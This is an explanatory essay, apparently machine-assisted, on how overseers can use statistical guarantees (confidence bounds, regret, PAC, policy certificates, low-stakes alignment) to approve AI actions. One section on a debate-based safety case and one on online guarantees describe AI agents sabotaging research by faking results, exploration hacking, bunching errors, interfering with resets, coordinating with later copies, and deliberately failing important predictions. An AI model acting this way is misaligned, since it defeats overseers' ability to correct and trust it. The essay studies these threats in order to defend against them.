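# Guarantees given before an action and guarantees that hold on average afterward: which help an overseer decide what to allow next

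## What is the difference between a guarantee given before an action and one that holds on average?

A guarantee about an AI system is a statement, supported by proof, testing or argument, that limits how badly the system can perform. Guarantees matter most to whoever decides whether the system may go ahead. Some limit what can happen in the case being decided. Others limit only a total or an average over many cases, so they can hold even if that case goes badly.

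The overseer is the person, team or authority that can allow, refuse or stop what an AI system does next. Overseers make go/no-go decisions, a yes or no before something happens, at three levels. The smallest is a single action, as when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running commands on a computer) asks to delete a file or send a payment. The next is an episode, one complete run of a task, such as the treatment of one patient. The largest is a release, where a developer or regulator decides whether a new version of a system may reach its users, and a yes covers every episode and action that follows. Averages suit release decisions best, because the overseer is deciding about many episodes and actions at once, but even there they are not always enough. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on how companies evaluate digital products, notes that rare,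 damaging failures may be enough to block a launch even when average quality improves.

### What a guarantee consists of

A guarantee has four parts: what it covers, when the overseer learns it, what its probability ranges over, and what it assumes. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which software that acts on demand, such as a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor, handles 4,602 test demands without failing. The testers can then claim with 99% confidence that its probability of failing on a demand is below 0.1%. This claim covers a failure rate, and the overseer can learn it after the tests but before the system enters service. The 99% expresses how strongly the test record supports the claim, not the chance that the next demand will succeed. The claim assumes that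 the testers picked demands with the same probabilities as in real use and recognised every failure.

Misreadings tend to be about what the probability applies to. A 50% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value half the time over many repetitions, but people often take it to mean that a particular interval has a 50% chance of containing the value. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* illustrates the problem with rescuers who try to locate a submersible from its bubbles. Several procedures give them 50% intervals with the same centre but different widths, so the narrower ones lie inside the wider ones. If each interval had a 50% chance of containing the true position, the position would have no chance of being inside the widest interval but outside the narrowest. Nothing the rescuers know supports that. The 50% describes how often each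 procedure succeeds over many uses, and the rescuers have to act on a single use.

### Timing and scope

An overseer can ask whether a guarantee is available before a case begins, and whether it holds for that case or only on average over many. These are separate questions, because a guarantee available beforehand may still hold only on average. For example, a traveller can look up an airline's punctuality record before boarding, but the record describes all the airline's flights. People often confuse the two questions and assume that any guarantee available in time must be about the case at hand.

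Guarantees for AI systems differ in when they arrive and what they cover. A regret bound limits a learning system's total loss over all its episodes, relative to some comparison policy (a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions). Theorists can prove one before the first episode, but it covers only the total. A benchmark score is a system's average result on a fixed collection of test tasks. The overseer has it before release, and it describes the average task. A conformal prediction set is a set of possible outcomes that should contain the true one with a stated probability. It is available before each decision, but the probability holds on average over cases. A policy certificate, introduced in *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019), is a bound on how far an episode's expected result can fall short of the best achievable. The learning system computes it before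 each episode, so the overseer has a guarantee about that specific episode in advance. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It comes before release and covers whatever its main claim covers, often a failure rate over the whole period of use.

Benchmark scores and conformal sets are therefore available before the action but still hold only on average. Conformal sets are easier to mistake for guarantees about a single case, because the overseer gets a new one for each patient or request. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites applied papers that call such sets "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty, a description the guarantee does not support.

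*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of the theory of systems that learn by trial and error, calls a guarantee "retrospective" if it has the form "after N episodes, the final policy is good", and "prospective" if it bounds how far the current policy falls short. These terms describe timing better than scope. An overseer needs a stricter sense, in which a prospective guarantee is available before the decision and also limits what can happen in the case being decided. A retrospective guarantee is then any statement about a total or an average over many cases, without identifying which ones went or will go badly. This makes a conformal set retrospective even though it is available before the decision, which is a little awkward, but the definition emphasizes scope because that is where the mistakes happen.

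### When a guarantee changes the answer

Suppose an agent that writes software asks to merge a code change, that is, to add it to the version of a program that a company runs. A good merge gains 10 and a bad one loses 990, in whatever unit the company likes. A refusal gains and loses nothing. If p is the chance that the merge is bad, the expected result of a yes is

10 × (1 − p) − 990 × p = 10 − 1,000p,

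which is above zero only when p is below 1%. So the overseer should allow the merge only if the chance of a bad one is below 1%. For any gain G and loss L, the threshold is G / (G + L). Raise the cost of a bad merge to ten million and it drops to about one in a million, a level at which very few guarantees of any kind would be strong enough to support a yes.

Doctors have reasoned this way for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease, one above which testing is worthwhile and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without testing. A test is therefore useful only if its result could move the probability across the treatment threshold, as *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for physicians, explains. In a patient with typical angina, the chance of coronary artery disease is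 already about 90%. An abnormal exercise test raises it to 98% and a normal one lowers it to 76%, but most physicians would start treatment at either figure, so they don't need the test to decide.

The same goes for the overseer of the code merge. Suppose an automated check misses 10% of bad changes and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. Whether its result affects the decision depends on how likely the overseer thinks the change is to be bad before running it. If that chance is 3%, a clean result lowers it to 0.34% and the merge can go ahead. If it is 20%, a clean result still leaves 2.7%, so the overseer refuses the merge whatever the check finds. If it is 0.05%, even a flag raises it only to about 0.45%, so the overseer allows the merge either way.

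Hullman and colleagues define the value of a piece of information as the gap between the best expected result with it and the best expected result without it. At a starting chance of 3%, the overseer's best choice without the check is to refuse, which yields nothing. With the check, the expected result is 5.76 per request, so the check is worth 5.76. At 20% or 0.05%, the check is worth zero. Hullman and colleagues also warn against judging decisions by how they turned out. An overseer who says yes at 0.34% makes the right decision given what they know, even if the merge then goes wrong.

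Organisations can waste information in a similar way. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) argues that evaluating an agent is valuable only if the result determines what gets repaired. In the deployment it studied, findings arrived every fortnight while the production system changed three times.

### Averages and the case at hand

The p in the merge rule is the chance that this merge is bad. Overseers usually have a rate over many merges instead, and the two can fall on different sides of the threshold. Suppose one in 200 of the agent's changes is bad. That rate, 0.5%, is below the 1% threshold, and approving every merge gains 5 per merge on average. But suppose also that a tenth of the changes touch the database, and that 4.1% of those are bad against 0.1% of the rest. The overall rate is still 0.5%, but it is the wrong number to use for a database change, because each one the overseer allows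 loses 31 on average. Refusing database changes and allowing the others would raise the average over all requests from 5 to 8.1.

In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid imagines a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain every evening. Another has a crystal ball, announces either 0% or 100%, and is always right. Both pass the basic test of calibration, that the average forecast should match the proportion of rainy days, but only the second helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella tomorrow.

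It is not clear that an individual case has a probability of its own for the overseer to insist on. Dawid gives the example of the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. An insurer can look up the death rate among people who share Sam's age, sex and smoking habits, but the answer depends on which characteristics the insurer picks, and any short list leaves out things the insurer may know about Sam. Longer lists do not obviously help, because the group that matches Sam shrinks until only Sam is in it. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) attributes it to the fact that one person belongs to many such groups at once.

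Code changes belong to many groups too. The overseer could use this agent's record across all its projects or every agent's record on this project, and would probably get two different numbers. Dawid gives the example of a student about to sit a statistics exam. The student's risk of failing could be the rate at which the student fails other exams or the rate at which other students fail this one. Each rate leaves out information that the other includes, and combining them properly is hard.

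Whether a probability "holds for this case" is partly a matter of degree, because any probability is relative to some body of information. An average carries over to a new case to the extent that the overseer knows nothing that sets this case apart from the cases behind the average. The formal version of this condition is called exchangeability, which means that reordering the past and new cases would not change their joint probability. New information can break this condition, so an overseer who knows that the test server was down last night should not rely on the agent's usual failure rate this morning. Hullman and colleagues make a related point about calibrated probabilities, where about 1% of the cases that receive a 1% forecast turn out bad. A decision maker who applies a threshold to such a probability can still do worse than one who also uses private knowledge that the model lacked.

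### Risk and confidence

Even for a well-chosen group of cases, the overseer may be unsure how often things go wrong. That rate is the risk, say 0.5% of merges. Confidence is how sure someone is of a bound on the risk, say 99% sure that it is below 0.5%. The two percentages are easy to confuse, and "a 99% guarantee" could refer to either. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) treats "how much" confidence an assurance case, such as a safety case, provides as a natural question.

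Both numbers affect the merge decision. When the overseer is unsure of the failure rate, the chance that the next merge is bad is the mean of all the rates they consider possible, each weighted by how plausible they find it. A small chance of a very high rate can account for most of that mean. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, compared judgements that all put the most likely failure rate at 0.3%. The mean was 0.4% with modest doubt around that figure and 1% with wide doubt, the point at which the overseer should stop approving merges. They also asked 12 experts to assess a safety function from a nuclear case study. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that the rate was below 1%, but the mean of their beliefs was still 1%.

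Assessors will often commit to only one pair of numbers: a bound y on the failure rate, and a doubt x that the bound is wrong. Bishop and colleagues work out the worst that is compatible with such a pair. With probability 1 − x the rate sits right at the bound, and with probability x the system fails every time, so the chance of failure on the next demand is at most

y × (1 − x) + x = x + y − xy.

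If there is 99% confidence that merges go bad less than 0.05% of the time, the formula gives a worst-case risk of 1.05%. An overseer who plans for the worst should still refuse, even though the claimed risk is twenty times below the 1% threshold. At 95% confidence, the worst-case risk is about 5%. Confidence must be above about 99.05% to bring it under the threshold.

This is a harsh way to account for doubt, since it treats being wrong about the rate as certain failure. If the overseer could be sure that the true rate was no more than 100 times the claimed one, the worst case would fall to about 0.1% and the merge could go through. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this kind of limit and warn that it is harder to defend. They also observe that engineers often do analysis and verification that raise confidence without changing the system. Under the merge rule, that added confidence can be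 enough for the overseer to allow a merge it would otherwise have refused.

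## What does low regret tell an overseer about the next episode, and when is it enough?

Regret adds up what a learning system loses while it learns. Let V* be the best expected result that any policy can achieve in an episode, and Vₖ the expected result of the policy that the system follows in episode k. The optimality gap of that episode is

Δₖ = V* − Vₖ,

and the regret after T episodes is the sum

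R(T) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T.

Theorists prove upper bounds on R(T) that hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small allowed chance that unlucky data makes the bound fail. For good algorithms the bound grows like √T, so the average gap shrinks like 1/√T. Over a long run, the system therefore does nearly as well on average as if it had known the best policy from the start. Steier describes regret as an average-case measure, suited to long-running systems in work where occasional mistakes are tolerable.

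Suppose a system treats 10,000 patients in turn, with a gap for each patient between 0 (as good as possible) and 1 (complete failure), and its regret is proven to be at most 100. The average gap is then at most 0.01. The system could meet this bound by losing 0.01 on every patient, or by treating 9,900 perfectly and failing completely on the other 100, who could come at any point, including the end. Even after a flawless record, the bound allows the system to fail completely on the next patient and the 99 after that, because none of the permitted regret has been used up.

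This reading is pessimistic, because most learning systems probably make their worst mistakes early, but an overseer needs a separate argument to count on that. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (*Unifying PAC and Regret*, 2017) point out that in drug treatment, regret does not distinguish rare severe complications from frequent minor side effects. Because regret bounds grow with the number of episodes, a system with an optimal bound could keep giving some patients the worst possible treatment forever.

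### Counting mistakes instead of adding up losses

PAC bounds (for "probably approximately correct") count bad episodes. Choose a tolerance ε and let N(ε) be the number of episodes, over an unlimited run, whose gap exceeds ε. In the version that Dann and colleagues use, an algorithm is PAC if

P( N(ε) > F(ε, δ) ) ≤ δ,

where F is a limit known in advance. With ε = 0.1 and F = 50, for instance, at most 50 patients ever receive treatment that falls short by more than 0.1, unless the data are unlucky. Gaps below the tolerance do not count at all. A system that falls short by 0.05 on every patient satisfies the bound, and over 10,000 patients its regret is 500. Many PAC algorithms do behave like this, because they stop learning once they have found a policy within the tolerance.

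Uniform-PAC, which Dann and colleagues introduced, closes that gap by requiring the limit to hold at every tolerance at once:

P( N(ε) > F(ε, δ) for some ε > 0 ) ≤ δ.

If F is 1/ε², at most 4 episodes have a gap above 0.5 and at most 100 have a gap above 0.1, so severe failures are rarer than mild ones. A regret bound follows. An episode with a gap of 0.3 counts towards N(ε) for every ε below 0.3, so adding up the counts across all tolerances recovers the sum of the gaps. Over T episodes no count can exceed T, which gives

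R(T) ≤ ∫₀¹ min(T, 1/ε²) dε = 2√T − 1.

For 10,000 episodes that is 199. A Uniform-PAC system also converges to the best policy with high probability, which neither a regret bound nor an ordinary PAC bound ensures.

The reverse step, from regret to a count of mistakes, is not possible in general. Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep its expected regret growing more slowly than T on every problem and also have a finite PAC bound at small tolerances. For example, a system may be choosing between two treatments, and the one that looks worse may actually be better but have had a run of bad luck. To keep expected regret low in that case too, the system must keep trying that treatment occasionally, forever. If the treatment really is worse, each of these deliberate trials is a mistake, so the system never stops making mistakes.

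The limits on the number of bad episodes are also large. Dann and colleagues' algorithm, UBEV, has a Uniform-PAC bound that depends on the number of states a patient or machine can be in, the number of actions and the number of steps per episode. They ran it on random test problems, the smallest with 5 states, 3 actions and 10 steps. For a problem of that size, with the tolerance set at a tenth of the largest possible gap, the bound is about 750,000 bad episodes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. UBEV learned much faster than that kind of worst-case figure suggests, but only the worst-case bound is proven.

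Even a small limit would not identify the bad episodes. An overseer can't count severe failures and relax after the fourth, because nobody observes the gaps. V* is unknown while the system is still learning, and a patient can do badly under the best policy or well under a poor one.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, object that all three measures leave room for an arbitrarily bad policy at any finite time. They propose a stronger requirement, that with probability at least 1 − δ every round t satisfies

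Δₜ ≤ F(δ, t),

where F eventually falls as t grows, at best like 1/√t. An overseer can work out this limit before the round starts, so it is a prospective guarantee about the policy in use. Whether a system can have it depends on how it explores. Some algorithms discard an option for good once the data show that it is inferior, and Liu and colleagues show that these can meet the requirement at close to the best possible rate. Optimistic algorithms, which favour whatever might still turn out to be best, cannot, since they return to bad options that they have tried too little. At least one optimistic algorithm has a nearly optimal Uniform-PAC bound and still falls short of this requirement.

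This guarantee requires a long wait. With ten options and 95% confidence, again leaving out constants, the limit for one of the discarding algorithms drops below 0.01 after about two million rounds. The policy may be good enough much sooner, but the formula would not show it, because it depends only on the round number and the size of the problem. Policy certificates, by contrast, use the data the system has gathered.

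### From a regret bound to the next patient

There is a simple way to make a regret bound look forward. Suppose the hospital saved the policy that the system used for each of the 10,000 patients. The overseer draws one of them at random, each with equal chance, stops it from learning any further and uses it for the next patient. Its expected gap is

(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T) / T = R(T) / T ≤ 100 / 10,000 = 0.01.

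How the losses fell across the episodes doesn't matter, because the random draw averages over them. The draw is essential because the regret bound alone does not rule out that the latest policy is one of the 100 failures. Most people would pick that policy, on the reasonable assumption that it has learned the most.

Steier remarks that sufficiently tight regret analyses convert back into PAC guarantees, while Dann and colleagues prove that regret bounds do not. These claims are compatible because they use different definitions of PAC. Steier's survey defines it by the quality of one policy delivered after a set number of episodes, and drawing an old policy at random delivers such a policy. Since its expected gap is at most 0.01, the chance that its gap exceeds 0.1 is at most 10%. Dann and colleagues count mistakes over an unlimited run, and the random draw does not limit those.

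As with the code merges, the expected gap also depends on how likely the bound is to hold. If the regret bound holds with only 95% probability, the same worst-case formula gives an expected gap of about 0.06 instead of 0.01.

Freezing a policy also changes how the risk is spread. If the losses came from 100 complete failures, the overseer has a 1% chance of drawing one of those policies. That is a 1% risk of failure for a single patient, but for a release it is a 1% chance that the system fails on every patient from then on. Drawing a new policy for each patient would have the same average result but spread the failures out, at about one patient in a hundred. However, a frozen policy can be tested because it doesn't change, and a few trial runs should expose one that fails completely.

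The calculation assumes that the next episode is like the earlier ones. Each Vₖ is an average over the patients who might arrive, so the figure of 0.01 no longer applies if the hospital starts to admit a different population, or if the overseer knows that the next patient takes a drug that few earlier patients took. The system's own actions can also break the assumption, for example if the antibiotic it prescribes most has bred resistant bacteria. The policy must also stay frozen, because any further learning produces a policy that was not in the draw.

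### Low regret compared with what?

So far we have compared the system with the best achievable policy. That standard is often too ambitious, so theorists compare the system with the best member of a chosen set of strategies, called the comparison class. Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), defines this kind of guarantee for predictors in *Online guarantees and AI control*. A predictor has an online guarantee if, on any sequence of data, the total quality of its predictions is close to that of the best fixed predictor in the class. The class could be all linear formulas, or every strategy that a living human could carry out.

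An online guarantee is attractive because it needs no assumption about where the data come from. The main alternative, which Christiano calls a batch guarantee, applies only to new cases from the same source as the training cases, and real cases after training usually differ. But an online guarantee protects an overseer against distribution shift only while the system keeps receiving feedback and learning from it. Once training stops, the system can do arbitrarily badly on new kinds of cases. Even with continued training, the class must contain a strategy that handles the new cases well. Otherwise the system can match the best strategy in the class and still do badly.

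Regret depends on what the system can learn from each case. A forecaster who sees how the weather turned out can score every method, including those nobody used. Regret then grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies in the class, which is about 14 for a million strategies. A system that learns only about the strategy it tried has to try them all, so its regret grows with the number itself.

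Low total regret can also hide deliberate failure. Christiano imagines a predictor that is guaranteed to perform at human level and is far better than humans at predicting some trivial detail. Its gains on that detail let it get important predictions completely wrong on purpose and still meet the guarantee. Suppose it makes 9,900 trivial predictions, scoring 0.02 points more than a human on each, and 100 important ones, scoring 1 point less on each. It finishes 98 points ahead of the human, so its regret is negative even though it got every important prediction wrong.

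Christiano considers this behaviour very unnatural and would rather exclude it than cope with it. One remedy is to enlarge the comparison class to include people who consult the predictor but use their own judgement for important decisions. They would do much better than the predictor alone, so the predictor would have high regret. Christiano still calls this "an unsatisfying approach, to say the least". Weighting the loss by importance seems at least as useful for an overseer, because trivial successes could no longer offset serious failures, but someone would have to identify the important cases in advance.

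### When the average is enough

Sometimes a bound on the total is all an overseer needs. An AI system might run thousands of tests for flaws in another system. If it botches 10% of them, the overseer loses those tests, but the tested system does not fail in 10% of its uses as a result. The overseer can make up for the loss by running more tests, as long as the botched ones don't all concern the same flaw.

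Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, turns this into a definition. A setting is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Three quantities make this precise. T is the number of decisions. The delay k is how many decisions the system makes before training on the latest data can affect it. The stake ρ is the most that one decision can change the total result, assuming that an aligned system makes all later decisions. The goal is to finish within an amount of order

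ρk√T

of what an aligned system would have achieved.

Suppose one decision can lose at most $10 (ρ) and retraining takes effect after 100 decisions (k). If the unstated constant is 1, the bound ρk√T limits the total loss over a million decisions (T) to 10 × 100 × 1,000 = $1 million, or $1 per decision. Over a hundred million decisions, the limit is $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the decisions earn. The bound is uninformative for the first 10,000 decisions, because ρk√T is below the maximum possible loss, ρT, only when T is above k².

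Under the formula, an overseer can also halve the bound by halving either the delay or the most that one decision can lose, for example with spending limits or backups. If a system starts to act ten times as fast but is retrained at the old pace, the delay, counted in decisions, becomes ten times as long. If a single decision could lose $10 million, the bound for a million decisions is a trillion dollars, which is too large to be useful to the overseer.

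Christiano's argument for the bound starts from the actual run and replaces the system's decisions with aligned ones, one at a time. Each replacement changes the total by at most ρ, and together they account for the whole shortfall. The shortfall is therefore a sum of losses on single decisions, which regret bounds for continual training can limit. The standard proof assumes a convex loss, one shaped like a bowl, so that every step downhill leads towards the best solution. Neural networks' losses aren't convex. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold anyway, relative to the best model that training can find, and says the experiments so far fit this view, but it hasn't been proved. The argument also assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision was, which nobody has when some consequences take years to appear.

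Low stakes alone do not make a system safe. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that no single decision can do much damage, but the situation still deteriorates through thousands of tiny changes that humans do not understand. Retraining can correct such changes only if the measure of success reflects them.

### A safety argument that rests on an error rate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is the most detailed attempt to build on the low-stakes idea. It describes an agent that does AI research inside an AI company. Developers send questions to a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works there for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main worry is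 that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

Human judges may not be able to tell whether such work is correct, so the agent learns through debate. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a judge, in practice a model that imitates human judgement, settles small pieces of the argument. The systems receive rewards accordingly. The safety case then needs four claims:

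1. Training has brought the systems close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. Systems that play this well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During use, continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The claim about good play could fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out, and call it a major gap. Even good play might not lead to correct answers, because a debater might win with a false argument whose flaw neither side can feasibly find, and human judges may share systematic biases that repetition does not average out.

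Continued training is supposed to keep the error rate down as circumstances change. Debates cover every answer and action during use, and the developers retrain the agent at regular intervals. The corresponding bound on the total loss is of order

ρk√T + ρε′T.

The new second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions. With the earlier figures and an ε′ of 1%, it adds $100,000 over a million decisions, a tenth of the first term. At a hundred million decisions the two terms are equal. Beyond that, errors that debate never catches make up most of the total, and the loss per decision cannot fall below 10 cents however long training continues.

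Whether the agent can still cause a disaster depends on how many bad actions a disaster takes, a number Buhl and colleagues call Z. Suppose effective sabotage takes ten bad actions, and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, or one expected error per run. If errors were independent, ten or more would occur in about one run in ten million. But an agent that can bunch its errors together could take ten bad actions in every tenth run and none in the others, with the same average. Buhl and colleagues account for coordinated errors by assuming that every error is as harmful as it can be, and they rely on frequent retraining and on the resets to stop bad actions from accumulating. They also warn that the agent might interfere with the resets, or coordinate with later copies of itself without communicating.

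When stakes are high, a few errors can cause an unacceptable outcome, so the claim that errors cannot do this fails by definition. The claim about a stable error rate also fails, because retraining corrects a mistake only after it has happened, which is too late if the mistake was a catastrophe. The overseer would need evidence beforehand that the agent will not behave differently in use than it did in training, whether because circumstances have changed or because it was faking good behaviour. Buhl and colleagues suggest applying debate to candidate actions before the agent takes them, which would reduce errors but not remove the problem. They do not think the argument is strong with current techniques even when stakes are low, and they expect that the most dangerous systems will not be in low-stakes settings. The argument may be most useful for an early, carefully confined system that helps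 with research on making later ones safe.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Trial and error cannot limit irreversible harm, because the first trial may cause it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of an agent's two actions leads to high rewards forever, and the other leads to low rewards forever. The agent has no information to tell them apart, so it can't rule out either action or safely try one.

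Most regret theorems avoid the problem by assumption. Some assume that the environment resets after each episode, as the definitions at the start of this discussion do. Others assume that the agent can always return to a good state. A less obvious way is to judge the agent only against what was still achievable after its own mistakes. An agent in Hell then has no further regret, since all actions there are equally bad. Anyone who reads a regret bound for a high-stakes system should check whether it judges the agent this way, because an agent could then cause a catastrophe and still get a perfect score.

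*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can also learn by asking a mentor to show what they would do in the current situation. The agent must come close to the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is the product of the chances at every step. A low average risk is not enough, because at 0.1% per step, the chance of getting through 10,000 steps without catastrophe is about 1 in 22,000. The agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor therefore has to approach zero as the run gets longer, while an ordinary regret bound only makes the average extra risk per step approach zero.

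The first result is that, in general, an agent whose requests for help become rare over a long run is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor would certainly avoid one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where advice about one region is useless in the others. An agent that seldom asks has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and there are enough of them to make a catastrophe nearly certain.

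If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for an agent to learn when mistakes are harmless, the agent can make both its total extra risk and its rate of requests for help approach zero as the run gets longer. The later paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this result to an agent that must also earn rewards, with no resets and an unlimited number of possible states. That paper measures regret by comparing separate runs by the mentor and the agent from the same starting point. If the agent gets stuck in a bad state while the mentor reaches a good one, regret includes the full difference in their rewards.

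The method needs a measure of how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, with the difference at most L times the distance between them. Before each step the agent works out what it would do, and looks for a nearby situation in which the mentor showed it the same action. If there is one, it goes ahead. Otherwise it asks. It also asks at random now and then, to keep learning. With situations described by n numbers, the regret and the number of requests over T steps are both at most of order

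T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

apart from logarithmic and constant factors.

Both quantities grow more slowly than T, so the agent eventually becomes self-sufficient. How soon depends heavily on n. For n = 1 and a million steps, the formula gives about 32,000 requests, or one step in 31. For n = 10 it gives about 534,000, more than half of all steps, and the share falls to 1% only after 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data could reduce the need for requests. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor's performance, so if the mentor would crash the car, the agent may too.

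Still, the asking rule also limits the risk added by each action the agent takes without asking, and this limit is available before the agent acts. The agent acts without asking only if the mentor has shown it the same action in a situation within some threshold distance d of the current one. Under the assumptions, the action therefore adds at most L × d to the risk of catastrophe, compared with what the mentor would have done. The agent can follow the rule without knowing L, but the overseer needs L to calculate the limit. The overseer also has to trust the measure of distance, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is an open problem.

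## Can a learning system say how good its next episode will be?

Some learning systems can give a bound, before their next episode, on how badly it will go, at least on small problems. This is useful because performance can drop sharply during learning, for example when the system starts to explore situations it has rarely seen. A regret bound allows such drops and can't be used to predict them. *Policy Certificates*, by Dann and colleagues, describes algorithms that output a new bound before every episode, so an overseer can step in when the bound is too weak.

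### What a certificate contains

Before episode k, and after receiving details such as the patient's age and test results, the algorithm outputs three things: the policy it will follow, an interval Iₖ for that policy's expected result Vₖ, and a number cₖ that limits the policy's optimality gap Δₖ. It has an IPOC bound (for "individual policy certificates") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it meets two conditions:

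1. In every episode, Vₖ lies inside Iₖ and Δₖ ≤ cₖ.
2. The certificates cₖ are small often enough. In the cumulative version, c₁ + … + c_T ≤ F(W, T, δ) for every number of episodes T. In the mistake version, for every tolerance ε, at most F(W, ε, δ) episodes ever have cₖ > ε.

F is a limit that theorists derive in advance, and W stands for properties of the environment, such as its number of states. The definition also requires cₖ to be at least the width of Iₖ.

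An algorithm could meet the first condition by always issuing the widest possible certificate. If gaps range from 0 to 1, a certificate of 1 is never wrong but useless. The second condition rules this out, because certificates that stay at 1 add up to T and exceed every smaller tolerance in every episode. It also forces the policy to improve, since the true gap is never larger than the certificate.

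The probability 1 − δ covers all the certificates in a run together. An overseer who reads certificates for 10,000 patients has at most a δ chance of seeing any that are wrong. With a separate 95% guarantee for each patient, about 500 could be wrong.

### How the algorithm computes it

The main algorithm is ORLC, for "optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates" (reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error). For each state and action, it records how often the pair has occurred, the average reward, and which states followed. These records form an estimated model of the environment.

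Before each episode, ORLC works backwards through this model from the last step to the first and calculates two values for every action. The optimistic value is the average reward plus the estimated value of what follows, plus a margin for error that shrinks as data accumulate. The pessimistic value subtracts the margin instead. In each state, the policy takes the action with the highest optimistic value. At the start of the episode, the optimistic value Uₖ is an upper bound on the best achievable result V*, and the pessimistic value Lₖ is a lower bound on the policy's own expected result. So

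Δₖ = V* − Vₖ ≤ Uₖ − Lₖ = cₖ.

The range from Lₖ to Uₖ also serves as the interval Iₖ, because no policy can do better than the best one.

The lower bound is harder to prove. Ordinary margins of error assume that the quantity being estimated was fixed before anyone collected the data, but here the same data determine the policy. Dann and colleagues avoid this problem by first estimating the value of continuing with the best policy, a value that doesn't depend on the data. They then subtract an allowance for how far the current policy may fall short of the best one, which the algorithm already has as the difference between its optimistic and pessimistic values for the next step.

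With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the number of episodes with a certificate above ε is at most of order

SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε,

apart from logarithmic factors. For 5 states, 3 actions, 10 steps and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible gap, that is about 76,500 episodes. For small tolerances, no algorithm can do substantially better. The certificates even speed up learning, because the lower bounds let the algorithm use tighter margins when it explores.

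### An overseer with a tolerance

Suppose each episode is one patient, the system chooses between treatments A and B, and outcomes run from 0 to 1. Doctors have already given each treatment to 100 patients, with average outcomes of 0.70 for A and 0.50 for B. The overseer lets the system treat a patient only if the certificate is at most 0.1. Otherwise a doctor treats the patient, usually with A, and the system learns from the result. The table uses ORLC's margins for this problem at 95% confidence and assumes the averages stay the same.

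| Patients given A so far | Range for A | Range for B | System's choice | Certificate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.47 to 0.93 | 0.27 to 0.73 | A | 0.46 | Refuse |
| 1,000 | 0.63 to 0.77 | 0.27 to 0.73 | A | 0.15 | Refuse |
| 2,300 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.27 to 0.73 | A | 0.10 | Allow |
| 6,400 | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.27 to 0.73 | B | 0.46 | Refuse |

After 6,400 patients, the upper end of A's range has fallen just below the upper end of B's, so the system is about to try B again. The certificate jumps before any patient receives B, a warning that a regret bound can't provide.

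But if the overseer keeps refusing B and doctors keep giving A, no new data on B arrive, so the system keeps proposing B and the certificate stays at 0.46. The limit on large certificates doesn't apply here, because it is guaranteed only when the system carries out its policies. The overseer could allow some closely supervised trials of B, or stop the learning and keep the policy that gives A, which is within 0.06 of the best achievable.

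The tolerance in this example may also be the wrong test. If doctors on their own average 0.60, the system is worth using once the lower end of A's range passes 0.60, after about 550 patients instead of 2,300. A policy with a gap of zero can still be bad for the patient if no available treatment works. An overseer who has an alternative should probably look first at the interval for the expected result.

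### From certificates to PAC and regret bounds

A mistake-version IPOC bound implies the guarantees discussed under regret. Every gap is at most its certificate, so an episode can have a gap above ε only if its certificate is also above ε. For every ε, at most F(W, ε, δ) episodes have such a certificate, so at most that many have such a gap. This is a Uniform-PAC bound, and therefore also a PAC bound. At least one of the first F + 1 episodes must have a certificate of ε or less. If all episodes are alike, that episode's policy is within ε of the best, and the overseer can identify it by its certificate.

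Dann and colleagues bound regret by adding up the certificates in the same way as the gaps under Uniform-PAC. In the earlier example, the certificates for 10,000 episodes therefore sum to at most 199, so regret is also at most 199. The cumulative version bounds regret directly because it already limits this sum.

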